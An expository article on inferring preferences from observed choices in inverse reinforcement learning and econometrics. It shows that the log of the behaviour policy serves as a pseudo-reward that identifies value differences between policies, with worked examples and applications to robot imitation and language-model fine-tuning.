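# Comparing policies from observed behaviour without identifying the reward

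## Rewards, policies and what observed choices can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it did. Economists work on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In both fields the record contains the situations the agent met and the actions it took, but not the rewards, the numbers that would measure how far each action served the agent's aims. An observer can try to reconstruct the reward from this record. A more modest goal is to work out whether a different way of choosing would have served the same aims better, and by how much.

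The situation is common. A hospital's records show each patient's condition and the treatment the physician ordered, but not how the physician weighed a chance of cure against side effects. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists others: workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, expert pilots flying helicopters. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add robots and artificial agents. Suppose the hospital is considering a guideline under which the physician would operate less often. The question is then whether the guideline beats the physician's current practice by the physician's own lights. (The standard really is the agent's. If the physician cares partly about finishing the shift on time, then a policy can score well by getting the physician home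 early.)

### The value of a policy

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) illustrates the definitions. Rust studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept or replaced the engine in each bus. Rust had about ten years of odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses.

The *state* $s$ is what the decision-maker faces at a given step, here the mileage since the last engine replacement. The *action* $a$ is the choice to keep or replace the engine. The *transition law* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after that choice. A kept engine gains a month's mileage, and a new engine starts from zero. The *latent reward* $r^\dagger(s,a)$ is the payoff that the agent acts on and the observer never sees. For Zurcher it is the negative of a cost. Rust knew roughly what a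 replacement cost (about \$8,000 on average for the newer buses) but had no data on how much Zurcher minded an engine failing on the road with passengers aboard.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. "Replace at 200,000 miles" is a policy, and so is "replace with a probability that increases with mileage". The policy the observed agent follows is the *behaviour policy*, written $\pi_0$.

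Payoffs arrive over time, so comparing policies requires some way of adding them up. The usual device is a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward. The *policy value* is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the starting states and over everything that can happen afterwards under $\pi$ and $P$. A policy that earns 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

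Nobody computes this by adding up infinite futures. Let $q^\pi(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

$$q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, q^\pi(s',a').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the policy's next action. For a fixed policy, this gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action, and the system has exactly one bounded solution because $\gamma$ is below 1. Averaging $q^\pi$ over the policy's actions and the starting states gives $V(\pi)$. The equations are also linear in the reward, so adding a term to the reward adds that term's discounted sum to the value.

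### When the log has no rewards

If the record did contain rewards, the comparison would be a standard case of off-policy evaluation, which Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, define as estimating the value of a new policy from data that a different policy collected. An algorithm in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this from a log of states, actions and rewards. It estimates $P$ by counting how often each action led from one state to another, and $r$ by averaging the logged rewards for each pair of state and action. It then works out how often the new policy would visit each state, multiplies these frequencies by the estimated rewards and adds up the results.

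Without a reward column, the logged choices can still be counted, but there are no rewards to average. *DOLCE* (2025) lists importance weighting and doubly robust estimation among the usual tools, and both also need some recorded rewards. Importance weighting averages the rewards from logged episodes, giving more weight to those in which the agent happened to act as the new policy would. Doubly robust estimation combines such weights with a fitted model of the rewards.

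An observer with a long enough log can learn the transition law and the behaviour policy, but still lacks the reward function needed to turn a forecast of events into a score. The observer can only infer it from the agent's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how the agent's choices depend on its rewards.

### Two research traditions

Rust's article is the usual starting point on the economic side. Operations researchers had long taken the costs of a machine as given and derived the best time to replace it. Rust described his task as the "inverse" problem of inferring the costs from observed replacements. His method was slow because it had to solve Zurcher's planning problem again for every candidate set of costs. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, introduced a method that avoids these repeated solutions. They proved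 that, when the distribution of the random part of payoffs is known, the probabilities with which people choose each option determine the differences in long-run value between the options. An economist can estimate those probabilities from how often people choose each option. Hotz and Miller applied the method to married couples' choices about contraception and sterilisation, where the older approach required too much computation because there were so many possible family histories.

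In machine learning, the problem goes back to Stuart Russell, who noted in 1998 that it has no unique answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy was exactly optimal and characterised every reward that would make it so. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy, and it includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues dropped the assumption of exact optimality in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Their data were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and real drivers do not always take the best route. Their model gave every route some probability and made better routes exponentially more likely.

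The two literatures developed separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed that a later version of the maximum-entropy method and Rust's procedure are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This is because both assume the same model of choice.

### The soft-optimal model

Call an agent *soft-optimal* if it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's long-run value, divided by a *temperature* $\tau$:

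$$\pi_0(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q^\dagger(s,a)/\tau\}}{\sum_b \exp\{Q^\dagger(s,b)/\tau\}}.$$

This is the softmax rule. The long-run value in it is

$$Q^\dagger(s,a) = r^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\dagger(s'),$$

and the *soft value* $V^\dagger$ of a state is

$$V^\dagger(s) = \tau \log \sum_b \exp\{Q^\dagger(s,b)/\tau\}.$$

The last two lines form the *soft Bellman equation*. In the ordinary Bellman equation for a perfect optimiser, the value of a state is the value of its best action. The soft version replaces that maximum with a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which exceeds the maximum by at most $\tau$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the excess vanishes and the agent almost always takes the best action. When $\tau$ is large, the agent chooses nearly at random.

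The definition looks circular, since $Q^\dagger$ depends on $V^\dagger$ and the other way round. It isn't a problem. Start with any guess at $Q^\dagger$ and push it through the equations. If two guesses differ by at most $\Delta$ anywhere, then their soft values differ by at most $\Delta$ too, and after discounting the new guesses differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$. Repeating the step squeezes all guesses toward a single solution, as Kang proves in detail. So each reward leads to exactly one behaviour policy. (Nothing in this argument runs backwards, from one policy to one reward.)

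Observed behaviour cannot determine the scale of the rewards and the temperature separately, because doubling both leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the temperature arbitrarily, by convention at $\tau = 1$, so rewards and values are in units of the agent's own randomness rather than dollars or years of life. They usually treat the discount factor as known too, because recovering it from choices requires extra assumptions or data.

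Why would anyone choose like this? There are two standard answers, and they describe rather different agents.

### An agent that likes variety

Suppose the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is the *entropy* of its choice probabilities, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and greatest when all actions are equally likely. At every step the agent collects its reward plus this bonus, and it picks the policy with the largest expected discounted total.

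Take a single state first, with actions worth $x_a$. The agent picks probabilities $p_a$ to maximise $\sum_a p_a x_a + H(p)$, subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_a$ to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ for the constraint, gives

$$x_a - \log p_a - 1 - \eta = 0.$$

Hence $\log p_a$ equals $x_a$ plus a constant that is the same for every action, so $p_a$ is proportional to $e^{x_a}$, which is the softmax rule. Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives a maximum of $\log\sum_a e^{x_a}$, which is the soft value. For a problem with many steps, let $x_a$ be $Q^\dagger(s,a)$, the current reward plus the discounted soft value of what comes next. The same calculation then applies at every state and gives the soft Bellman equation.

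The bonus has to be for the entropy of the agent's own choices, given the state it is in. Researchers call the sum of these entropies over time *causal entropy*, and the soft-optimal model above uses it. The taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues instead spread probability over whole paths. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this coincides with Ziebart's 2010 causal-entropy model when transitions are deterministic, as they were on the taxi drivers' road map. When transitions are random, the two models differ. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the entropy of a whole path then includes the randomness of the transitions. An agent that maximised path entropy would therefore be rewarded for choosing actions with more random outcomes.

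### An agent that knows something the observer does not

The economists' answer starts from the wide range of mileages at which Zurcher replaced bus engines, from 82,400 to 387,300. If only mileage mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine that passed a fixed cutoff. One could keep the cutoff and add random error to it, but Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because it derives behaviour from optimal choice and then lets the agent depart from the optimum for no reason. He proposed instead that Zurcher also saw things the odometer does not register, such as a rattle or a mechanic's opinion, and responded to them optimally.

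Each action $a$ carries a *shock* $\varepsilon(a)$, a part of the payoff that the agent sees before choosing and the observer never sees. The agent takes the action with the largest $Q^\dagger(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The agent makes no errors, and its choices look random only to someone who cannot see the shocks. The model assumes that the shocks are fresh draws at each step and affect the next state only through the action that the agent picks. Rust conceded that his version of this assumption was strong.

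The softmax rule follows if the shocks are independent and come from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x-\delta)})$. The location $\delta$ shifts the whole distribution, and choosing it to be minus Euler's constant (about $-0.577$) makes the average shock zero. The useful property concerns maxima. Write $\nu_a$ for $Q^\dagger(s,a)+\delta$, the location of the total payoff from $a$, and $S$ for $\sum_a e^{\nu_a}$. All the payoffs lie below $x$ with probability

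$$\prod_a \exp(-e^{-(x-\nu_a)}) = \exp(-S e^{-x}),$$

which is again a Gumbel distribution, now with location $\log S$. Its mean is $\log S$ plus Euler's constant, and with the chosen $\delta$ that comes to $\log \sum_a \exp Q^\dagger(s,a)$, the soft value. For the choice probability, take the density of action $k$'s payoff at $x$, multiply by the probability that every other payoff is lower, and integrate:

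$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\nu_k} e^{-x} \exp(-S e^{-x})\,dx = \frac{e^{\nu_k}}{S}.$$

The common shift $\delta$ cancels from the ratio, which leaves the softmax rule with $\tau = 1$. A different average shock would move every long-run value by the same constant without changing the choices.

### Why the record cannot separate them

A single choice between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0, shows how closely the two stories match. The softmax rule gives A a probability of $e/(e+1)$, about 73%, and B 27%. The soft value is $\log(e+1)$, about 1.31, of which expected reward contributes only 0.73. For the agent that likes variety, the other 0.58 is the entropy of a 73/27 split. For the agent with private information, it is the average shock attached to the chosen action. This agent takes B only when B has an unusually good shock, so chosen shocks are better than average.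 The two figures are always equal because the average shock on a chosen action equals minus the logarithm of the probability of choosing it, and averaging that over the actions gives the entropy.

If both agents have the same reward, transition law and discount factor, they also have the same $Q^\dagger$ and $\pi_0$. The probability of any sequence of states and actions is the product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the choice probabilities, and all three are the same for both agents. Kang concludes that no amount of such data can statistically distinguish the two formulations. An observer therefore cannot tell from the data whether the extra 0.58 is part of the agent's welfare. The policy value defined earlier excludes it and counts only rewards.

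### What it means to identify something

A quantity is *point-identified* if the distribution of the data, together with the assumptions, fixes it to one number. It is *partially identified* if they only narrow it to a set of more than one possibility. Identification concerns what an observer could learn from an endless record with no sampling error, so it is a separate issue from having too little data. If such a record establishes only that $x - y = 3$, it identifies $x - y$ and any quantity that depends only on that difference, but it identifies neither $x$ nor $y$.

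Rewards in the soft-optimal model, like $x$ and $y$, can't be determined individually from what the observer knows. Suppose the observer knows only the 73/27 split between actions A and B. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward, so A is worth 1 more than B. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit the record, but so do 101 and 100, or $-4$ and $-5$. Under all three pairs, a policy of always choosing A is worth half a unit more than one of tossing a fair coin. The policies' values are 1 and 0.5 under the first pair, 101 and 100.5 under the second, and $-4$ and $-4.5$ under the third.

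If the agent were a perfect optimiser that always chose A, the observer could conclude only that A is at least as good as B. The gap in value could be a thousand or zero. Apparent mistakes give the observer evidence about the size of that gap. An agent that takes the worse option 27% of the time cannot have much at stake in the choice, while one that takes it once in a million has a good deal. The observer can also rule out the all-zero reward in this example, because it predicts an even split and the recorded choices are not evenly split. These inferences are only as reliable as the assumed link between the frequency of a choice and its value.

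The example had no future steps. With several steps, an extra 100 points for being in some state no longer cancels out, because a policy that reaches the state more often collects the points more often. An agent offered that bonus would also behave differently on the way there. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward leave soft-optimal behaviour the same, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces. Except in situations the agent never reaches, the only such changes are *shaping terms*, which add an amount for being in a state and subtract the discounted expected amount from the reward for the action that leads there. Infinitely many rewards still remain, and they can assign very different values to the same action.

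Van der Laan and colleagues and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) both prove that every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent's behaviour gives the same *value difference* between any two policies (how much better one is than the other), provided that the starting states, the transition law and the discount factor stay the same. The value difference can therefore be identified even when the reward is not.

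## The log of the behaviour policy as a stand-in for the reward

The proof that value differences survive an unknown reward is short, and it starts from the softmax rule. With the temperature set to 1, taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_0(a \mid s) = Q^\dagger(s,a) - V^\dagger(s)$. Writing out $Q^\dagger$ turns this into

$$\log \pi_0(a \mid s) = r^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,(PV^\dagger)(s,a) - V^\dagger(s),$$

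where $(PV^\dagger)(s,a)$ is short for $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\dagger(s')$, the expected soft value of the next state. The observer can learn the left-hand side from the log, but sees neither the latent reward nor the soft value on the right.

### Every reward that fits

Suppose a reward $r^\dagger$ produces the behaviour policy. Pick any bounded function $c$ of the state and form a new reward,

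$$r'(s,a) = r^\dagger(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,(Pc)(s,a).$$

To see how an agent with this reward would act, guess that its soft value is $V^\dagger + c$. Its long-run action values are then

$$r' + \gamma P(V^\dagger + c) = r^\dagger + \gamma PV^\dagger + c = Q^\dagger + c.$$

So the value of every action in state $s$ rises by the same amount, $c(s)$. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials also rises by $c(s)$. This confirms the guess, because the soft Bellman equation has only one solution. In the softmax rule, the factor $e^{c(s)}$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

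Heading for states with a large $c(s)$ also brings no advantage, because the shaping term subtracts the exact value of the coming $c(s)$ in advance.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this half of the result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed in 1999 that shaping never changes what a perfect optimiser should do, and that no other change to the reward guarantees this when the transition law is unknown. Their theorem is about changes that preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. In a single environment, a perfect optimiser's behaviour also fits many rewards that differ by more than shaping, so, as Cao and colleagues point out, shaping terms don't describe all the rewards that could explain its policy.

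For a soft-optimal agent they do. Let $r'$ be any reward that produces $\pi_0$, and let $V'$ be its soft value. The identity at the start of this derivation holds for $r'$ and $V'$ just as it does for $r^\dagger$ and $V^\dagger$, with the same $\log \pi_0$ on the left. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$r' - r^\dagger = (V' - V^\dagger) - \gamma P(V' - V^\dagger),$$

which is a shaping term with $c = V' - V^\dagger$.

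Cao and colleagues put the result in a form that is easier to use. Choose any function $v$ of the state. Then exactly one reward both produces $\pi_0$ and has $v$ as its soft value, namely

$$r_v = \log \pi_0 + v - \gamma Pv.$$

To check this, we add $\gamma Pv$ to both sides, which gives action values of $\log \pi_0 + v$. The logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is $v + \log 1 = v$, as required. Cao and colleagues rule out any other soft value by looking at the states where it would exceed $v$ by the most and by the least. Discounting forces both differences to be zero. They note that Magnac and Thesmar published a similar result in economics in 2002, using a different model of randomness.

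The observer is therefore missing one number per state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ in total. The remaining $n$ numbers are the soft values. An agent's choices in a state show how it compares the actions available there, but not how much it values being in that state. For example, we can infer from Zurcher's decisions about engines with 150,000 miles on them how much he preferred keeping such an engine to replacing it overall, but we can't separate the part of that preference that came from the month ahead from the part that came from later months.

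### The simplest reward in the set

Now choose $v = 0$ in every state. The formula gives

$$r_0(s,a) = \log \pi_0(a \mid s).$$

The logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities, called the pseudo-reward, is one of the rewards that would have produced its behaviour. An agent with this reward has a soft value of zero everywhere, because the exponentials of the reward are the choice probabilities, which sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The agent's average reward is zero or negative, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, but the entropy bonus offsets it exactly.

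Every state such an agent might reach is worth the same, so it would make the same choices if it considered only immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods assume that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which implicitly treats the demonstrator as short-sighted. They add that this is consistent with soft-optimal behaviour because the soft value can be any function. Behaviour in a single environment could therefore never disprove the assumption.

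The usual way to fit a reward to data is to search for the reward under which the observed choices are most probable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that if any reward function is allowed, this search has a trivial solution, which is to estimate the behaviour policy and take its logarithm. No other reward fits better. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the analyst has found the latent reward. $\log \pi_0$ will usually be a poor guess at that reward, although it gives the right answer to one kind of question.

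### Why every policy shifts by the same amount

Take any policy $\pi$, however different from the agent's own, and follow it for $T$ steps. At each step, score the chosen action by $\log \pi_0$ instead of by the latent reward. By the identity, the expected discounted total is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r^\dagger(s_t,a_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\{\gamma^{t+1}V^\dagger(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t V^\dagger(s_t)\right\}\right].$$

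The second sum telescopes. Step 0 contributes $\gamma V^\dagger(s_1) - V^\dagger(s_0)$, step 1 contributes $\gamma^2 V^\dagger(s_2) - \gamma V^\dagger(s_1)$, and so on, so each soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends are left, $\gamma^T V^\dagger(s_T) - V^\dagger(s_0)$. The soft value is bounded, so the first of these fades to nothing as $T$ grows. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $S_0$ for the starting state. Then

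$$V_{\log \pi_0}(\pi) = V_{r^\dagger}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[V^\dagger(S_0)].$$

The last term depends on where the process starts and on the latent reward. It doesn't depend on $\pi$. For any two policies with the same starting states, it cancels:

$$V_{\log \pi_0}(\pi_1) - V_{\log \pi_0}(\pi_2) = V_{r^\dagger}(\pi_1) - V_{r^\dagger}(\pi_2).$$

This theorem is due to van der Laan and colleagues. They prove it without the sum, by showing that the pseudo-reward's action values plus $V^\dagger$ satisfy the latent reward's Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

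In the hospital, an analyst can find out whether the guideline beats current practice by the physician's own standards without knowing how the physician weighs cure against side effects. The analyst estimates how often the physician orders each treatment for each kind of patient, takes the logarithms, and forecasts their discounted total under the guideline and under current practice. If the physician is soft-optimal, the difference between the totals is the value difference.

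The telescoping works only if the discount factor and transition law in the sum are the ones behind the agent's choices, because otherwise the soft values from neighbouring steps don't cancel. $\log \pi_0$ must also be finite at every state and action the evaluated policy reaches, so the agent must sometimes take every action that the policy would take. Van der Laan and colleagues assume that the agent takes every action with probability above some fixed positive number.

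*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves the equality for each starting state separately. The analyst can therefore compare two policies under any mix of starting states, including one that differs from the mix in the data, but only if both policies start from the same mix.

### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, $x$ and $y$, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. The observer has watched long enough to know that the agent stays 80% of the time in $x$ and 50% of the time in $y$.

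We have two probabilities from which to find four rewards, so two numbers remain free, $V^\dagger(x)$ and $V^\dagger(y)$. Suppose their true values are 4 and 0. Then the reward for staying in $x$ is $\log 0.8 + 4 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1.777$, and the reward for moving from $x$ is $\log 0.2 + 4 - 0.5 \times 0 = 2.391$. The same calculation gives the other two rewards.

| State and action | Probability | Pseudo-reward $\log \pi_0$ | Latent reward |
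|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | 1.777 |
| $x$, move | 0.2 | −1.609 | 2.391 |
| $y$, stay | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| $y$, move | 0.5 | −0.693 | −2.693 |

Compare two policies that start in $x$. Always-stay earns the same reward at every step, so under the latent reward it is worth $1.777/(1-0.5) = 3.554$. Always-move alternates between 2.391 and −2.693, which comes to

$$\frac{2.391 - 0.5 \times 2.693}{1 - 0.25} = 1.392.$$

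The same calculations under the pseudo-reward give −0.446 for always-stay and −2.608 for always-move. Both values are lower by 4, the soft value of $x$, so always-stay is better by 2.162 under both rewards. The observer can compute this margin without the values in the last column.

In $x$, the pseudo-reward is lower for moving than for staying, even though the latent reward is higher for moving. The agent mostly stays because moving takes it to $y$, where its prospects are worse. Someone who read the pseudo-reward as a list of the agent's immediate likes and dislikes would wrongly conclude that the agent finds moving unpleasant.

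The observer also cannot tell how much better it is to start in $x$ than in $y$. The always-stay policy is worth −1.386 from $y$ under both rewards, but its value from $x$ is higher by 4.940 under the latent reward and by only 0.940 under the pseudo-reward. A different choice of $V^\dagger(x)$ and $V^\dagger(y)$ could make $y$ the better starting state.

### Finding the best policy

If the values of all policies shift by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. A policy that maximises the value of $\log \pi_0$ therefore also maximises the value of the latent reward, and the observer can find such a policy with any standard planning method.

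If only the immediate pseudo-reward counted, the policy that maximises it would take the agent's most frequent action in every state. When future pseudo-rewards count too, the policy also favours states where the agent nearly always takes the same action, because a probability near 1 has a logarithm near 0 and the penalty there is small.

In state $y$, the agent stays or moves with equal probability, but the policy that maximises the latent reward always moves from $y$ to $x$ and then stays there. With the log of the behaviour policy as the reward, the value of this policy from $y$ is $-0.693 + 0.5 \times (-0.446) = -0.916$, compared with $-1.386$ for staying in $y$ forever. Both values are the same under the latent reward, because $V^\dagger(y)$ is zero.

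The agent doesn't do this itself because its long-run values $Q^\dagger$, which are equal for the two actions in $y$, count the entropy bonus (or the average shock on the chosen action) as well as the reward. The agent's choices are more evenly split in $y$ than in $x$, so it collects more of this extra payoff in $y$. The policy value excludes the extra payoff. By that measure, the maximiser beats the agent's own behaviour by 0.600 from $x$ and by 0.357 from $y$, but whether the agent would be better off switching depends on whether the extra payoff is real.

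### When some options disappear

So far the observer has chosen the policies to compare. Often the more pressing question is what the agent would do if someone removed an option, and whether it would then earn more or less reward. For example, a regulator might ban a treatment, or a platform might drop a feature. The observer doesn't know the new policy in advance, because the agent will adapt to the change.

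Van der Laan and colleagues show that the pseudo-reward $\log \pi_0$ also works when some actions are removed. The shaping argument still applies, because a shaping term adds $c(s)$ to the long-run value of every remaining action in a state, and $c(s)$ cancels from the softmax. An agent that re-optimises over the remaining actions therefore ends up with the same policy under $\log \pi_0$ as under the latent reward. Once the observer has that policy, the theorem gives the difference between its value and the value of the old behaviour. The result also holds if the agent's temperature changes to another known value.

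In the two-state example, remove "move" from $y$, so that an agent that enters $y$ can never leave. Under the pseudo-reward, the soft value of $y$ falls from 0 to $-0.693/(1-0.5) = -1.386$. Call the new soft value of $x$ by the letter $w$. The soft Bellman equation requires

$$e^{w} = 0.8\,e^{0.5w} + 0.2\,e^{-0.693} = 0.8\,e^{0.5w} + 0.1.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $e^{0.5w}$, with positive root 0.910, so $w$ is about −0.189. The probability of staying in $x$ becomes $0.8/0.910$, or about 88%. The options in $x$ are unchanged, but the agent now moves less often because it can no longer leave $y$. An analyst who deleted the missing option from the data and rescaled the other probabilities would have missed this change.

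When the agent loses the option, its policy value starting from $x$ rises from −1.046 to −0.846, but its soft value falls by 0.189. The soft value is the total the agent maximises, which is reward plus an extra term from entropy or shocks. Removing an option cannot raise this total, because the agent could already ignore that option. The policy value counts only the reward, which rises because the agent now makes fewer low-reward choices. The extra term falls by more than the reward rises, so the total falls.

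The same thing seems to happen with real data. Van der Laan and colleagues re-examined a model of sick leave by Gilleskie (1998), using 731 bouts of acute illness among employed men in a 1987 American survey. On each of 5,356 days of illness, a man chose whether to work and whether to see a physician. The intervention blocks physician visits for the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.90, they estimated that the policy value would rise by 0.383 (95% confidence interval 0.310 to 0.455), while the discounted number of visits would fall by about 0.22 per illness. They also removed sterilisation from the choices of 2,104 couples in the contraception data that Hotz and Miller had studied. The estimated policy value rose again, by 0.352 at the same discount factor, and births hardly changed, because most of the couples who would have chosen sterilisation turned to temporary contraception.

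In the model, neither sick men who are kept away from doctors nor couples who lose access to sterilisation can be better off in total. Since the reward part of their payoff rose, the part that the policy value leaves out must have fallen by at least as much, so these estimates don't show a gain in welfare. They are still useful for forecasting behaviour, and the fall in visits agrees in direction with Gilleskie's original finding.

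The contraception estimate also needs log-probabilities for years in which some couples were not observed. A couple who chose sterilisation left the sample at that point, but without that option they would have gone on making choices every year. Their log-probabilities for those years have to come from other couples in similar circumstances, and Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies on this.

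### How the idea developed

Part of the result was already in Hotz and Miller's work of 1993. With Gumbel shocks, their inversion from choice probabilities to long-run values takes the form

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(b \mid s)} = Q^\dagger(s,a) - Q^\dagger(s,b).$$

The state's soft value cancels, as it does when we compare policies. But the equation only compares doing $a$ now with doing $b$ now, assuming the agent behaves as usual afterwards and receives the extra payoff from its later choices. Comparing two policies that differ at every step also requires the telescoping argument. Hotz and Miller used their inversion differently, to estimate the parameters of a reward function whose form they had specified beforehand.

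The pseudo-reward itself turned up in machine learning as something to avoid. Fu and colleagues were training two models against each other. One, the learner, tried to imitate an expert. The other, the discriminator, received a state and an action and estimated the probability that they came from the expert, using the formula

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $f$ is a function that training adjusts. The hope was that $f$ would end up as the expert's reward. When the learner has become a perfect imitator, however, the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time, and $D = 1/2$ means that $e^f = \pi$. So $f$ ends up as the logarithm of the expert's policy.

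Fu and colleagues recognised that the log of the behaviour policy is a valid reward, in the sense that the expert's behaviour is optimal for it. They called it heavily entangled because it scores each action by what the expert would do in the training environment. They wanted rewards that would still work after the environment changed, and in several of their experiments this one only led the learner to keep mimicking the expert. They therefore built a separate shaping term into $f$ so that the rest of $f$ could depend on the state alone. The entanglement does no harm when policies are compared within one environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* cites their remark and notes that they had not used it to identify anything.

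### Log-policies as rewards for robots

Researchers in imitation learning have meanwhile used the pseudo-reward to train better imitators. The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to recorded demonstrations. A cloned policy tends to drift: a small error takes it into a situation that the demonstrator never met, where it makes a larger one. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, clone the demonstrator first and then use the clone to define a reward,

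$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\left\{\log q(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\right\}.$$

Here $q$ is the cloned policy, $\alpha$ is the temperature and $p$ is a prior policy, usually one that gives every action the same probability. With such a prior, the second term is constant, so the formula equals the pseudo-reward plus a constant. They derive the formula by inverting the softmax rule and credit earlier inversions to Jacq and colleagues (2019) and Cao and colleagues.

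If the clone were perfect, further training on this reward at the same temperature would achieve nothing, since $\pi_0$ is already soft-optimal for $\log \pi_0$. The benefit comes from situations outside the demonstrations. Watson and colleagues design the cloned policy to fall back on the prior there, which makes the reward zero. In familiar situations, the demonstrator's actions score above zero and other actions score below it, so maximising the total reward encourages the robot to return to those situations. The identification theorem doesn't support the choice of zero, because the data contain no choice probabilities for situations outside the demonstrations.

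Starting from the clone also helps the robot keep what it learned from cloning. Other methods learn the reward and the policy together, and their early, inaccurate rewards tend to destroy that knowledge. Here the clone is close to optimal for the reward from the first step. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied the method to pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. The resulting policy matched or improved on the original model in all six simulated manipulation tasks and succeeded at least 90% of the time in five of them.

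To save computation, Scherer and colleagues first trained a small policy that only corrected the large model's actions, and took the reward from its log-probabilities. This reward was poor, they think because the small policy had learned the large model's errors rather than the demonstrator's behaviour. The log of a policy is informative about an agent's reward only if the policy is that agent's own. The successful experiments show that the pseudo-reward is a good training signal for tasks in which the demonstrators wanted what the experimenters measured, but don't test whether its value differences are numerically right.

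### Log-probabilities in language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat this as a decision problem in *Beyond Imitation*. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. They then consider supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to predict the tokens of good example responses. The fine-tuned model is a clone of whoever wrote the examples, so its log-probabilities are a pseudo-reward for the writers. There is no discounting, but the telescoping still works because every response ends and the soft value after the last token is zero.

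The log-probabilities of the tokens in a response add up to the log-probability of the whole response. In this case, if the theory holds exactly, the response with the highest latent reward is therefore the most probable one. Li and colleagues found this unhelpful because no token can add a positive amount to the total, so maximising it favours short responses. They treat this preference as a bias and remove it by subtracting the log-probabilities of an earlier version of the same model, saved halfway through fine-tuning.

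The half-trained model has its own pseudo-reward, so after the subtraction, value differences under the new reward equal those under the finished model's pseudo-reward minus those under the half-trained model's. The exact theorem no longer covers these differences. Li and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that the true improvement is at least the measured improvement minus $2H$ times the largest gap between the two rewards at any token, where $H$ is the maximum response length. For responses of several hundred tokens, the gap would have to be tiny for this bound to be useful.

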